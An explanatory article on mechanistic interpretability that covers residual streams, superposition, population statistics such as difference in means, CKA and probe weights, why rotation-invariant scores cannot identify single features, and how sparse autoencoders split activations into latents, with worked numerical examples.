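# From population statistics of neural network activations to interventions on single features

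## Activations, features and the three kinds of population

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which numbers inside a trained neural network carry which information, and how later parts of the network use them to compute its output. Much of its evidence is statistical. For example, a researcher runs a language model on several thousand texts, records the numbers at one layer, and finds that some pattern among them is stronger on average when the text is in French, or when the model is about to refuse a request. Many projects then strengthen or remove the pattern to try to change what the model writes, but using an average difference in this way is harder than it looks.

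### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which apply layers one after another. The model first turns each token into a fixed-length list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and thousands in a large one. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately.

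Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the list $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as the starting list plus everything that the layers have added so far (they leave out a rescaling step to keep the formula readable):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

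Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it. Each token position has its own residual stream, and the model converts its value after the last layer into scores for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. Each number belongs to one unit, so an activation is also a point in a space with one axis per unit. Interventions are easy to carry out because every layer only adds to the residual stream. A researcher can add something as well, and the later layers will process the altered sum exactly as they would any other.

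### Properties as directions

In the simplest arrangement, each property would have its own unit. A unit for the colour blue, for example, would have a high value when the text mentions blue and a value near zero otherwise. Vision networks do contain some units like this, such as curve detectors. In large language models they seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

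The usual alternative is that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many units. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the property is present. Projecting the activation onto the direction, by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products, measures the amount. The classic example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" serves as a gender direction.

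The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents properties as directions in its activation space. In its strong form, every property has a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ of directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite work showing that the strong form is false for some models, but find good support for the weak form, in which some properties have directions.

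The axes of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment on word vectors. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix, and building its inverse into the weights that come next, leaves the model's behavior unchanged but changes what every axis means. Inside an MLP the axes are special, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The word "neuron" usually refers to such a unit.

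Here, a feature is a property that the network represents and uses, whichever unit or direction carries it. The field has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three without committing to one, and Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of a definition among the field's most significant open questions. Barez and colleagues usefully combine two conditions, defining a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. A researcher can test the prediction by observing the model as it runs, but has to intervene on the model to test causal relevance.

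### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several properties that seem unrelated to a human observer. Such a neuron is a poor target for changing only one property, because raising or silencing it changes the others too.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without any loss of information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that lie along the axes of two neurons, so that each neuron tracks one feature. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back makes each neuron track one feature again.

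Superposition is a stronger condition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of others, called interference. Superposition is workable because features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs. Few texts mention both a given Norwegian lake and a given programming error, so the features for the two can overlap with little harm.

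Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list $x$ of made-up feature values, each zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$. The network rebuilds the input as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where $b$ is a learned offset and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $x'$ close to $x$, and each column of $W$ ends up as the direction of one feature.

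With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network keeps depends on how often they are active. If they are always active, the network keeps only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. If all five matter equally and each is active 5% of the time, the network keeps them all, and their directions form a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU step, the same network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, however rare they are.

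*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the interference between two neighbouring directions of the pentagon, which lie 72 degrees apart. When both features are active at strength 1, the reading along one of them is 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the other. Similarly, an intervention that pushes the activations by 1 along one direction also raises the readings along its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers those along the other two directions by 0.81.

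An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why rarity helps so much. Let two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that $f_1$ is present, and a negative $h$ means that $f_2$ is. This reading fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ that is one input in ten thousand, and the reading recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear reading, which can scale and shift $h$ but has no nonlinear step such as a ReLU, recovers half, no matter how rare the features are. So a low score from a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property off activations) does not show that the property is absent.

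Training also tends to produce this arrangement of opposites. In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues saw the network settle at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, with the features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and for large language models superposition remains one of several competing hypotheses. Even so, it is the main reason researchers look for many more directions than a layer has units.

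### Many units, many inputs, many copies

"Population" has three meanings in this literature. They are easy to confuse, partly because a single study often uses more than one of them.

In neuroscience, a population is a group of nerve cells, and a population code is a pattern of activity across the group. This idea competed with the "neuron doctrine", which treats the single cell as the unit that matters. Sharkey and colleagues note that experimenters have found polysemantic neurons in brains as well as in artificial networks. In a language model, the corresponding population is the units of one layer. A typical statistic is the cosine similarity of two activations, which is the sum of their unit-by-unit products divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

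Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether representations are additive. They ran an image network on a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture that contained both, and found that the sum of the first two activations was close to the activation for the combined picture. Across ten further examples, the similarity was well above a baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$), while adding raw pixels showed no such effect ($p \approx 0.88$). Ten examples is a small sample. Each similarity is computed over a population of units, whereas the p-value is computed over a population of pictures.

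In most work on language models, the population is a set of inputs, such as pictures or prompts. The researcher holds one unit or direction fixed and varies the input. The standard statistic is the difference in means, which is the average activation on one group of inputs, such as French prompts, minus the average on another, such as English prompts. The differences for all the units in a layer form a vector, which is itself a direction in the layer's activation space.

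Researchers now often compute population statistics for the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations using only a few of its thousands or millions of learned units, called latents. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because "feature" already has too many meanings. A latent is a candidate feature that still has to be shown to be one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the common practice of ranking latents by correlation with a behaviour, by difference in means or by a separate significance test for each latent, and then intervening on the top-ranked ones.

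The remaining population consists of copies of the same model design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. These copies differ internally even where they behave alike. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by correlating every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same inputs. The dictionary can also be retrained from different random starts while the model stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that only 30% of the latents recurred across random starts.

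A large sample of one kind does not make up for a small sample of another. The correlations between GPT-2 neurons were computed over 100 million tokens, but the claim that a neuron is universal is based on five copies of the model. Likewise, a million prompts can give a very precise difference in means for one latent in one SAE, but that latent may be missing from the next SAE trained on the same model.

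### From a crowd to a single change

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Ablation removes a latent's contribution by setting the latent to zero or to its average.

Either intervention changes a single feature in a single model, whereas the statistics describe a population when nobody intervenes. As Guo and colleagues write, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." There is therefore little dispute that a causal claim needs more than these statistics. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) says that supporting one requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change in the model.

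Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, which help to show how much a given statistic can establish. At the first level, the activation contains some information about the feature. At the second, a decoder of a stated type can recover the feature's value to a stated accuracy. The third is identifying the feature's own direction, and the fourth is finding that the model still behaves normally when a reconstruction replaces the activation. The fifth is the first level at which someone changes the feature, and the behaviour must then change by the claimed route. At the sixth, the account predicts the results of experimental changes that it was not fitted to. Meeting one level does not imply meeting those below it, and a feature's value can be easy to decode while its direction remains unknown. Correlations and differences in means belong near the bottom, however large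 the sample.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method for measuring feature importance had picked out 39 latents for this kind of task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changed the probability, although it changed the activation four times as much as zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent did. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, whereas one would expect removing a latent associated with the task to lower it. Guo and colleagues selected this example after their main analyses, using a rule that required such a contrast, so it shows that a ranking can mislead but not how often this happens.

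In other cases the statistic has been a fair guide. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports an ablation test on neurons that recur across copies of the model. Silencing all the non-universal neurons left the model's next-token predictions almost unchanged, whereas silencing the universal ones had a marked effect. Because the experiment removed neurons in groups, it is evidence that the universal set matters but does not show what any single neuron in the set does.

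To predict the effect of a single intervention from a population statistic, a researcher has to add an assumption or a measurement. One possible assumption is that the property has one direction and that the model responds to an artificial push along it as it does to natural variation. The researcher can instead measure the response. The model's gradients give the response to a very small push and require one backward pass per prompt. For a larger push, the most reliable measurement is the intervention itself, tested on prompts that weren't used to choose the latent.

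## What population statistics measure and why they do not single out a feature

Suppose a researcher runs a model on $n$ prompts and records the activation at one layer for the last token of each. This gives a table $X$ with one row per prompt and one column per unit. The statistics that interpretability researchers usually report summarize such a table, and some also need a label for each row, such as whether the prompt is in French. Each summary omits some information, and several omit what a researcher would need to pick one direction to change.

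### The formulas

Write $x_i$ for the activation on prompt $i$, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the average activations on the prompts with and without the property. The difference in means is

$$\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

It compares averages only.

The covariance matrix describes how the activations spread around their overall average $\mu$:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

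The entry of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for units $j$ and $k$ is positive when the two tend to be above their averages on the same prompts, and the diagonal holds the variance of each unit. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the directions $v$ for which $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along $v$. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those before it.

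The activations for two groups of prompts can have the same mean but different covariances, in which case $\delta$ is zero even though the activations still carry information about the property. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in an image model that classifies photographs of birds. Methods that delete an unwanted concept's direction could leave information about the concept in the covariance, and a probe that uses squared terms recovered it.

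The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $m$. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give $25/17$, or about 1.47, because the activations use two dimensions but use one of them much more. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer" version of the rank, which would be 2 here. With $n$ prompts, the ratio can't exceed $n-1$, because the activations vary in at most $n-1$ dimensions however many units the layer has. Guo and colleagues evaluated their latents on some groups of eleven or fewer prompts, whose activations vary in at most ten dimensions.

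Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, replaces the table with a square matrix that has a row and a column for every input. Each entry is either the distance $\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$ between two activations or their dot product $x_i^\top x_j$. Because the matrix is not indexed by unit, a researcher can compare a brain area with a layer of a network, or two networks of different widths, as long as both received the same inputs.

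Centred kernel alignment (CKA) boils that comparison down to one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, take two tables $X$ and $Y$ for the same inputs, subtract the average from every column, and compute

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 0 when no unit in one table covaries with any unit in the other, and 1 when the two matrices of dot products agree up to an overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it could match up corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, which earlier measures had failed to do.

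The last statistic is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe, which predicts the property from $w^\top x + b$. If both groups of prompts have the same covariance $\Sigma_g$ around their own averages, linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit such a probe, gives

$$w = \Sigma_g^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The probe starts from the difference in means and corrects it for covariance between units. A probe on a single latent has no such covariance to correct for. Guo and colleagues note that, for one latent and a yes-or-no property, the probe's coefficient is a rescaling of both the correlation and the difference in means. The rescaling depends on the latent's variance, so the three statistics can still rank a set of latents differently.

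### Why a similarity score cannot name an axis

A rotation of activation space multiplies every activation by a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. The argument that similarity and dimension measures do not identify single features has four steps.

1. A rotation preserves every dot product, since $(Rx)^\top(Ry) = x^\top R^\top R\,y = x^\top y$. It therefore preserves every length and distance.
2. The similarity matrix and CKA depend on the activations only through dot products between inputs. The participation ratio depends only on the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, and the rotated covariance $R\Sigma R^\top$ has the same ones. All of these measures come out the same before and after a rotation.
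3. A rotation changes what each axis means, because the new value of a unit is a weighted mixture of the old values of many units.
4. Two layers whose axes mean quite different things can therefore have identical scores, and nobody can work back from the score to the meaning of an axis.

A numerical version of the earlier example of two rotated neurons shows this. Suppose neuron 1 is 4 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, neuron 2 is 2 when a text contains program code and 0 otherwise, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}, \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$.

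| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French, no code | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| English with code | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| French with code | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |

Before the rotation, the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is 0. Afterwards, both variances are 2.5 and the covariance is 1.5. The eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, so the participation ratio stays at 1.47. The distance between the two French texts is still 2, and the CKA between the original and rotated tables is exactly 1.

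The individual neurons, however, have changed. Before the rotation, neuron 1 was a clean detector of French. Afterwards it still correlates with French at 0.89, but it also correlates with code at −0.45. Raising the rotated neuron 1 by 1 is equivalent to adding 0.71 to the original neuron 1 and subtracting 0.71 from the original neuron 2, which pushes the activation towards French and away from code. None of the scores in the previous paragraph would detect this change.

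The network's output may not reveal the rotation either, because the next weights can undo it if no nonlinear step comes in between, as in the thought experiment on word vectors. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single neuron could then stand for any feature while the output stays the same.

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. A tuning curve records how one nerve cell's average response depends on some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, consider a population of cells with bell-shaped tuning curves whose preferred angles are spread evenly. The curves determine the distance between the population's responses to any two angles, and therefore its geometry, but the geometry does not determine the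 curves. Shifting and rotating the responses produces cells with visibly different tuning curves, each a linear combination of the old ones, without changing any of the distances.

If the noise is equally large in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus, the distances between population responses still determine how well a decoder could tell any two stimuli apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei also show that narrow and wide tuning curves produce different geometries. With wide curves, the responses form something close to a circle and two principal components hold most of the variance, whereas narrow curves spread the responses over many dimensions. But the geometry does not show whether a few selective cells carry a given distinction or many cells share it, which is the first thing to know before intervening on a single cell.

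### How far the rotation argument reaches

The argument applies to scores that ignore rotations, but an additional constraint can rule out some rotations. Real neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, which rules out the 45-degree rotation in the example because it gives neuron 1 a value of −1.41 on English text with code. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) studies populations that encode the required information with as little activity and connection strength as possible. It proves that if the tuning curves are different enough from one another, every optimal population with a given similarity matrix contains the same single-cell responses. According to the paper, this justifies studying the tuning of single cells. The result requires both nonnegative activity and optimal coding, though, and entries of the residual stream can be negative.

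A score that is unchanged by rotation cannot show whether trained networks settle on particular axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares the "convergent basis hypothesis", that networks trained from different starting weights arrive at similar tuning curves, with the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that they share a geometry but their axes can point in any direction. To test them, the paper introduces a measure that is sensitive to rotation and gradually rotates the axes of image networks away from their trained positions. It reports evidence that deep hidden layers have privileged axes. This evidence concerns neurons, and it is consistent with the fact that the nonlinear step in an MLP acts on each unit separately.

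Similarity scores can also change when nothing important about the code has changed. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) study four neurons that together cover all the angles on a ring, each responding to half of it. If the whole arrangement is turned by any angle $\varphi$, a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers the stimulus perfectly. Yet the similarity between stimuli a quarter-turn apart is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which ranges from 0 to one half. The turned codes are equivalent for any task that treats all angles alike, but no rotation of activation space maps one onto another. CKA has a related weakness. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating some features or rescaling them unequally can lower the score between networks that match in every relevant sense.

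### A probe's weights and the signal's pattern

A probe does produce a direction, and it is tempting to treat that direction as the feature. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why this is a mistake, using two measurement channels, which could equally be two units of a layer. The first contains a signal $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat in a brain recording. The second contains only the distractor:

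$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best readout is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Its weights, $(1, -1)$, are equal in magnitude, but $x_2$ contains no signal. The probe uses $x_2$ only to cancel the distractor, so silencing that channel would leave all of the signal in place.

Haufe and colleagues therefore separate two vectors. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements. An activation pattern is the amount by which each channel changes when the signal changes by one unit, which in this example is $(1, 0)$. For a single signal, the covariance of the measurements converts a filter into its pattern:

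$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\text{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

Let $s$ have variance 1, let $d$ have variance 4, and let the two be uncorrelated. Then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The readout has variance 1, so the formula returns the correct pattern.

The distinction between the pattern and the filter matters when someone adds a vector to the activation. Adding the pattern $(1,0)$ raises the signal by 1 and leaves the distractor unchanged. Adding the filter $(1,-1)$ raises the probe's reading by 2, which looks like a stronger effect, but it also lowers $x_2$ by 1, so any later layer that reads the distractor from $x_2$ gets a lower value. In a language model, the distractor would be any other properties of the text that share those units.

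In a second example from the same paper, two groups of measurements have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and identical averages in the second, and the channels are negatively correlated within each group. On its own, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with group membership, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues were concerned about surgery as well as research, since a surgeon who used a map of classifier weights to choose which tissue to remove might cut out the wrong area and miss the right one.

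A good filter has to be at right angles to the distractor, so its direction depends heavily on the distractor. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extends this point from brain imaging to artificial networks. If the second channel held the distractor at half strength, $x_2 = d/2$, the best weights would be $(1,-2)$, although the signal's pattern would still be $(1,0)$. Probes for the same feature in the same model can therefore have different weights when trained on two sets of prompts, just because the prompts differ in what else they contain. The filter and pattern point the same way when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real neuroimaging data are almost always correlated.

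*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests interpreting only how accurately a probe predicts, not its weights. This is good advice for finding out whether a layer contains some information, but it doesn't help with choosing a vector to add to change the layer.

### What kind of direction means and probes do name

A difference in means gives such a vector, and the rotation argument does not apply to it. Rotating every activation by $R$ also rotates the difference in means, from $\delta$ to $R\delta$. In the two-neuron example it is $(4,0)$ before the rotation and $(2.83, 2.83)$ after, and both vectors point from the English texts to the French ones. Probe weights and principal components also rotate with the data. These statistics find the same direction whatever the axes are, which is why they work in the residual stream, where single units mean little.

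Haufe and colleagues also treat the difference in means as an activation pattern rather than a filter. It is exactly the activation pattern of group membership if every measurement is its group's average plus noise that has the same covariance in both groups. This seems to make the difference in means the natural candidate for steering, and a probe's filter the natural candidate for detection.

The difference in means points along everything that differs on average between the two groups of prompts, not just the feature used to define them. Suppose that three quarters of the French texts in the example contain code, and a quarter of the English ones do. The difference in means is then $(4,1)$, so adding it would push the activation towards code as well as French. A least-squares probe on the same sample has weights $(0.25, 0)$ and picks out French alone, because neuron 1 predicts the language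 perfectly. Haufe's formula converts those weights into a pattern, which again has the direction $(4,1)$. The pattern describes what accompanies French in this population of texts, whether or not French and code are connected in the model.

So neither vector is better in general, since the probe was misleading in the distractor example and the difference in means is misleading here. Balancing the sample so that code is equally common in both languages fixes the second case, but researchers can only balance the properties they think of. With real prompts, length, topic and register may all differ between the groups, and each difference would slightly change the vector's direction.

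Principal components are computed without labels, so they avoid the problem of badly matched groups. In the original two-neuron example they point along French and along code, but this is partly luck. If code produced a value of 4 rather than 2, the variance would be the same in every direction, and any two perpendicular axes would be principal components. Principal components must also be perpendicular to each other, whereas the features of a network in superposition cannot all be perpendicular.

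Means and probes are also limited because each gives a single direction for a question somebody has already asked. Finding features that nobody has labelled requires splitting the whole table of activations into directions and strengths at once, and the data alone are not enough to determine that split.

### The assumption that dictionary methods add

Arrange the activations as the columns of a matrix $Y$ and write it as $Y = AS$, where the columns of $A$ are directions and $S$ holds the strength of each direction on each input. Dorrell and colleagues give the standard reason why the split is not unique. For any invertible matrix $B$,

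$$Y = AS = (AB)(B^{-1}S)$$

so the directions $AB$ with strengths $B^{-1}S$ fit the data exactly as well. Rotations are one special case of $B$. Haufe and colleagues say the same about their own model and add that different assumptions generally lead to different factorizations.

Dictionary methods choose among these factorizations by assuming sparsity, meaning that on any one input most of the strengths are zero. Take the version of the example in which French and code both produce a value of 4, so that the covariance does not distinguish one set of axes from another. Across the four kinds of text, the original axes need four nonzero numbers: one for French alone, one for code alone and two for French with code. The axes rotated by 45 degrees need five. The relative gap widens as the two properties become rarer, because almost every text with either property then has only one of them, and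 such a text needs one nonzero number on the original axes and two on the rotated ones. A method that looks for the fewest active directions will therefore find the French and code directions without labels or information from the covariance.

Sparse autoencoders apply this assumption on a large scale. Paulo and Belrose retrained a dictionary from different random starts and found that, in practice, the assumption does not always lead to a unique answer. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare latents to the nerve cells that Kriegeskorte and Wei describe, because different sets of either can give the same geometry.

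Sparsity is plausible for language, but it is an assumption about the inputs as much as about the model. If French and code always appeared together in the training texts, one direction for the pair would describe every activation with a single number. The sparsest dictionary would then contain one latent for both properties, even if the model used them separately.

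## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into latents

A sparse autoencoder looks for a sparse split of this kind by gradient descent, which also trains the language model. Such sparse methods are older than large language models. Klindt and colleagues list earlier uses on word vectors, including a 2015 experiment in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. Participants were right 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from a sparse version of the same vectors.

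### Collecting activations and rebuilding them

The researcher first picks a site in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, and runs the model over a large body of text. Each token yields one activation $x$ with $n$ numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought may be too short to bring out the model's most interesting behaviour. A dictionary can only contain latents for properties that occur in its training text, so the choice of text matters as much as it does for a difference in means.

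Activations also need rescaling, because their typical length can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) divides them by a fixed number that makes their average squared length 1.

The encoder then computes one strength for each of $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned offset and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. The value that goes into $\sigma$ is the latent's pre-activation, and the value $f_i$ that comes out is its code. The decoder then builds a copy of the activation, $\hat{x}$, by adding up the latents' directions, weighted by their codes:

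$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,d_i$$

Each decoder direction $d_i$ is a column of a second learned matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$. The autoencoder uses the factorization $Y = AS$ again, with an added offset, where the columns of $A$ are the decoder directions and the encoder quickly computes $S$.

A latent therefore has two vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the activations and a decoder vector that writes to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, connect them to Haufe's distinction between filters and patterns. The encoder's weights are a filter, so they take the decoder direction as the representation of the feature. Researchers also add or subtract the decoder direction when they intervene on a latent.

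Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The function $S$ grows as more latents become active, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher gives up for sparsity.

### An example with three directions

Take an activation space with two dimensions and a dictionary with three decoder directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

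$$d_1 = (1, 0),\qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, with no offsets, each pre-activation is the dot product $d_i \cdot x$. When $\sigma$ is ReLU, it sets negative pre-activations to zero.

| Input | Pre-activations | Codes | Copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1 = (2, 0)$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
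| $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$ | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

The autoencoder rebuilds the first input exactly. For the second input, the code for $d_2$ is zero even though the input contains $d_2$ at strength 1, and the code for $d_1$ is too low. The two directions have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, so each lowers the other's pre-activation by half its own strength. An input $a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$ with positive strengths gives pre-activations of $a - b/2$ and $b - a/2$, so the code for $d_2$ is zero whenever $b$ is at most $a/2$.

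The decoder would rebuild the second input perfectly from the codes 2, 1 and 0, so the error comes from the encoder, which computes each code separately and cannot correct one code for the others. A trained encoder has its own weights and offsets and can reduce such errors, but it still has only one linear step and one nonlinear step.

These errors are rare when features are sparse. If each of the three features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present on half of inputs, 57% do.

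Sparsity also determines which codes are correct. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three codes does not change the copy. The codes (3, 2, 1) therefore rebuild the second input as well as (2, 1, 0) do, but a penalty on the number of active latents, or on the size of the codes, is lower for (2, 1, 0).

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The most direct penalty would be the number of active latents, known as $L_0$. Gradient descent cannot use it directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number unchanged. The first SAEs for language models therefore used ReLU with the $L_1$ penalty, which is the sum of the codes:

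$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Training could lower this penalty without making the codes sparser, by shrinking every code and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. To prevent this, researchers fix the decoder directions at length 1 or multiply each code in the penalty by the length of its direction.

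A second problem, shrinkage, remains. Suppose a single latent has to represent the input $(2, 0)$. Its loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the trained code is 1.8, so ablating the latent would subtract only 1.8 of the 2 and leave a tenth of the property in place.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a trained decoder, keeping the same latents active, and searching for the latent values that best reconstructed the original activations. In autoencoders trained with an $L_1$ penalty, these values were larger on average than the encoder's.

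ReLU also lets through weak false readings. In the toy network's pentagon, an input with one feature at strength 1 gets codes of 1, 0.31 and 0.31, where the two smaller codes come from interference on neighbouring directions. Lowering all the offsets by 0.31 removes the false readings but also reduces the correct code to 0.69, because the offset affects both whether a latent is active and how strong it is.

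### TopK and JumpReLU

The TopK version, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\right),\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

With TopK, the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Without a penalty pushing the codes down, the improved codes in the shrinkage test showed no upward bias. TopK dictionaries also reconstructed activations more accurately than $L_1$ dictionaries with the same number of active latents, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew.

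TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix only the average number of latents per token.

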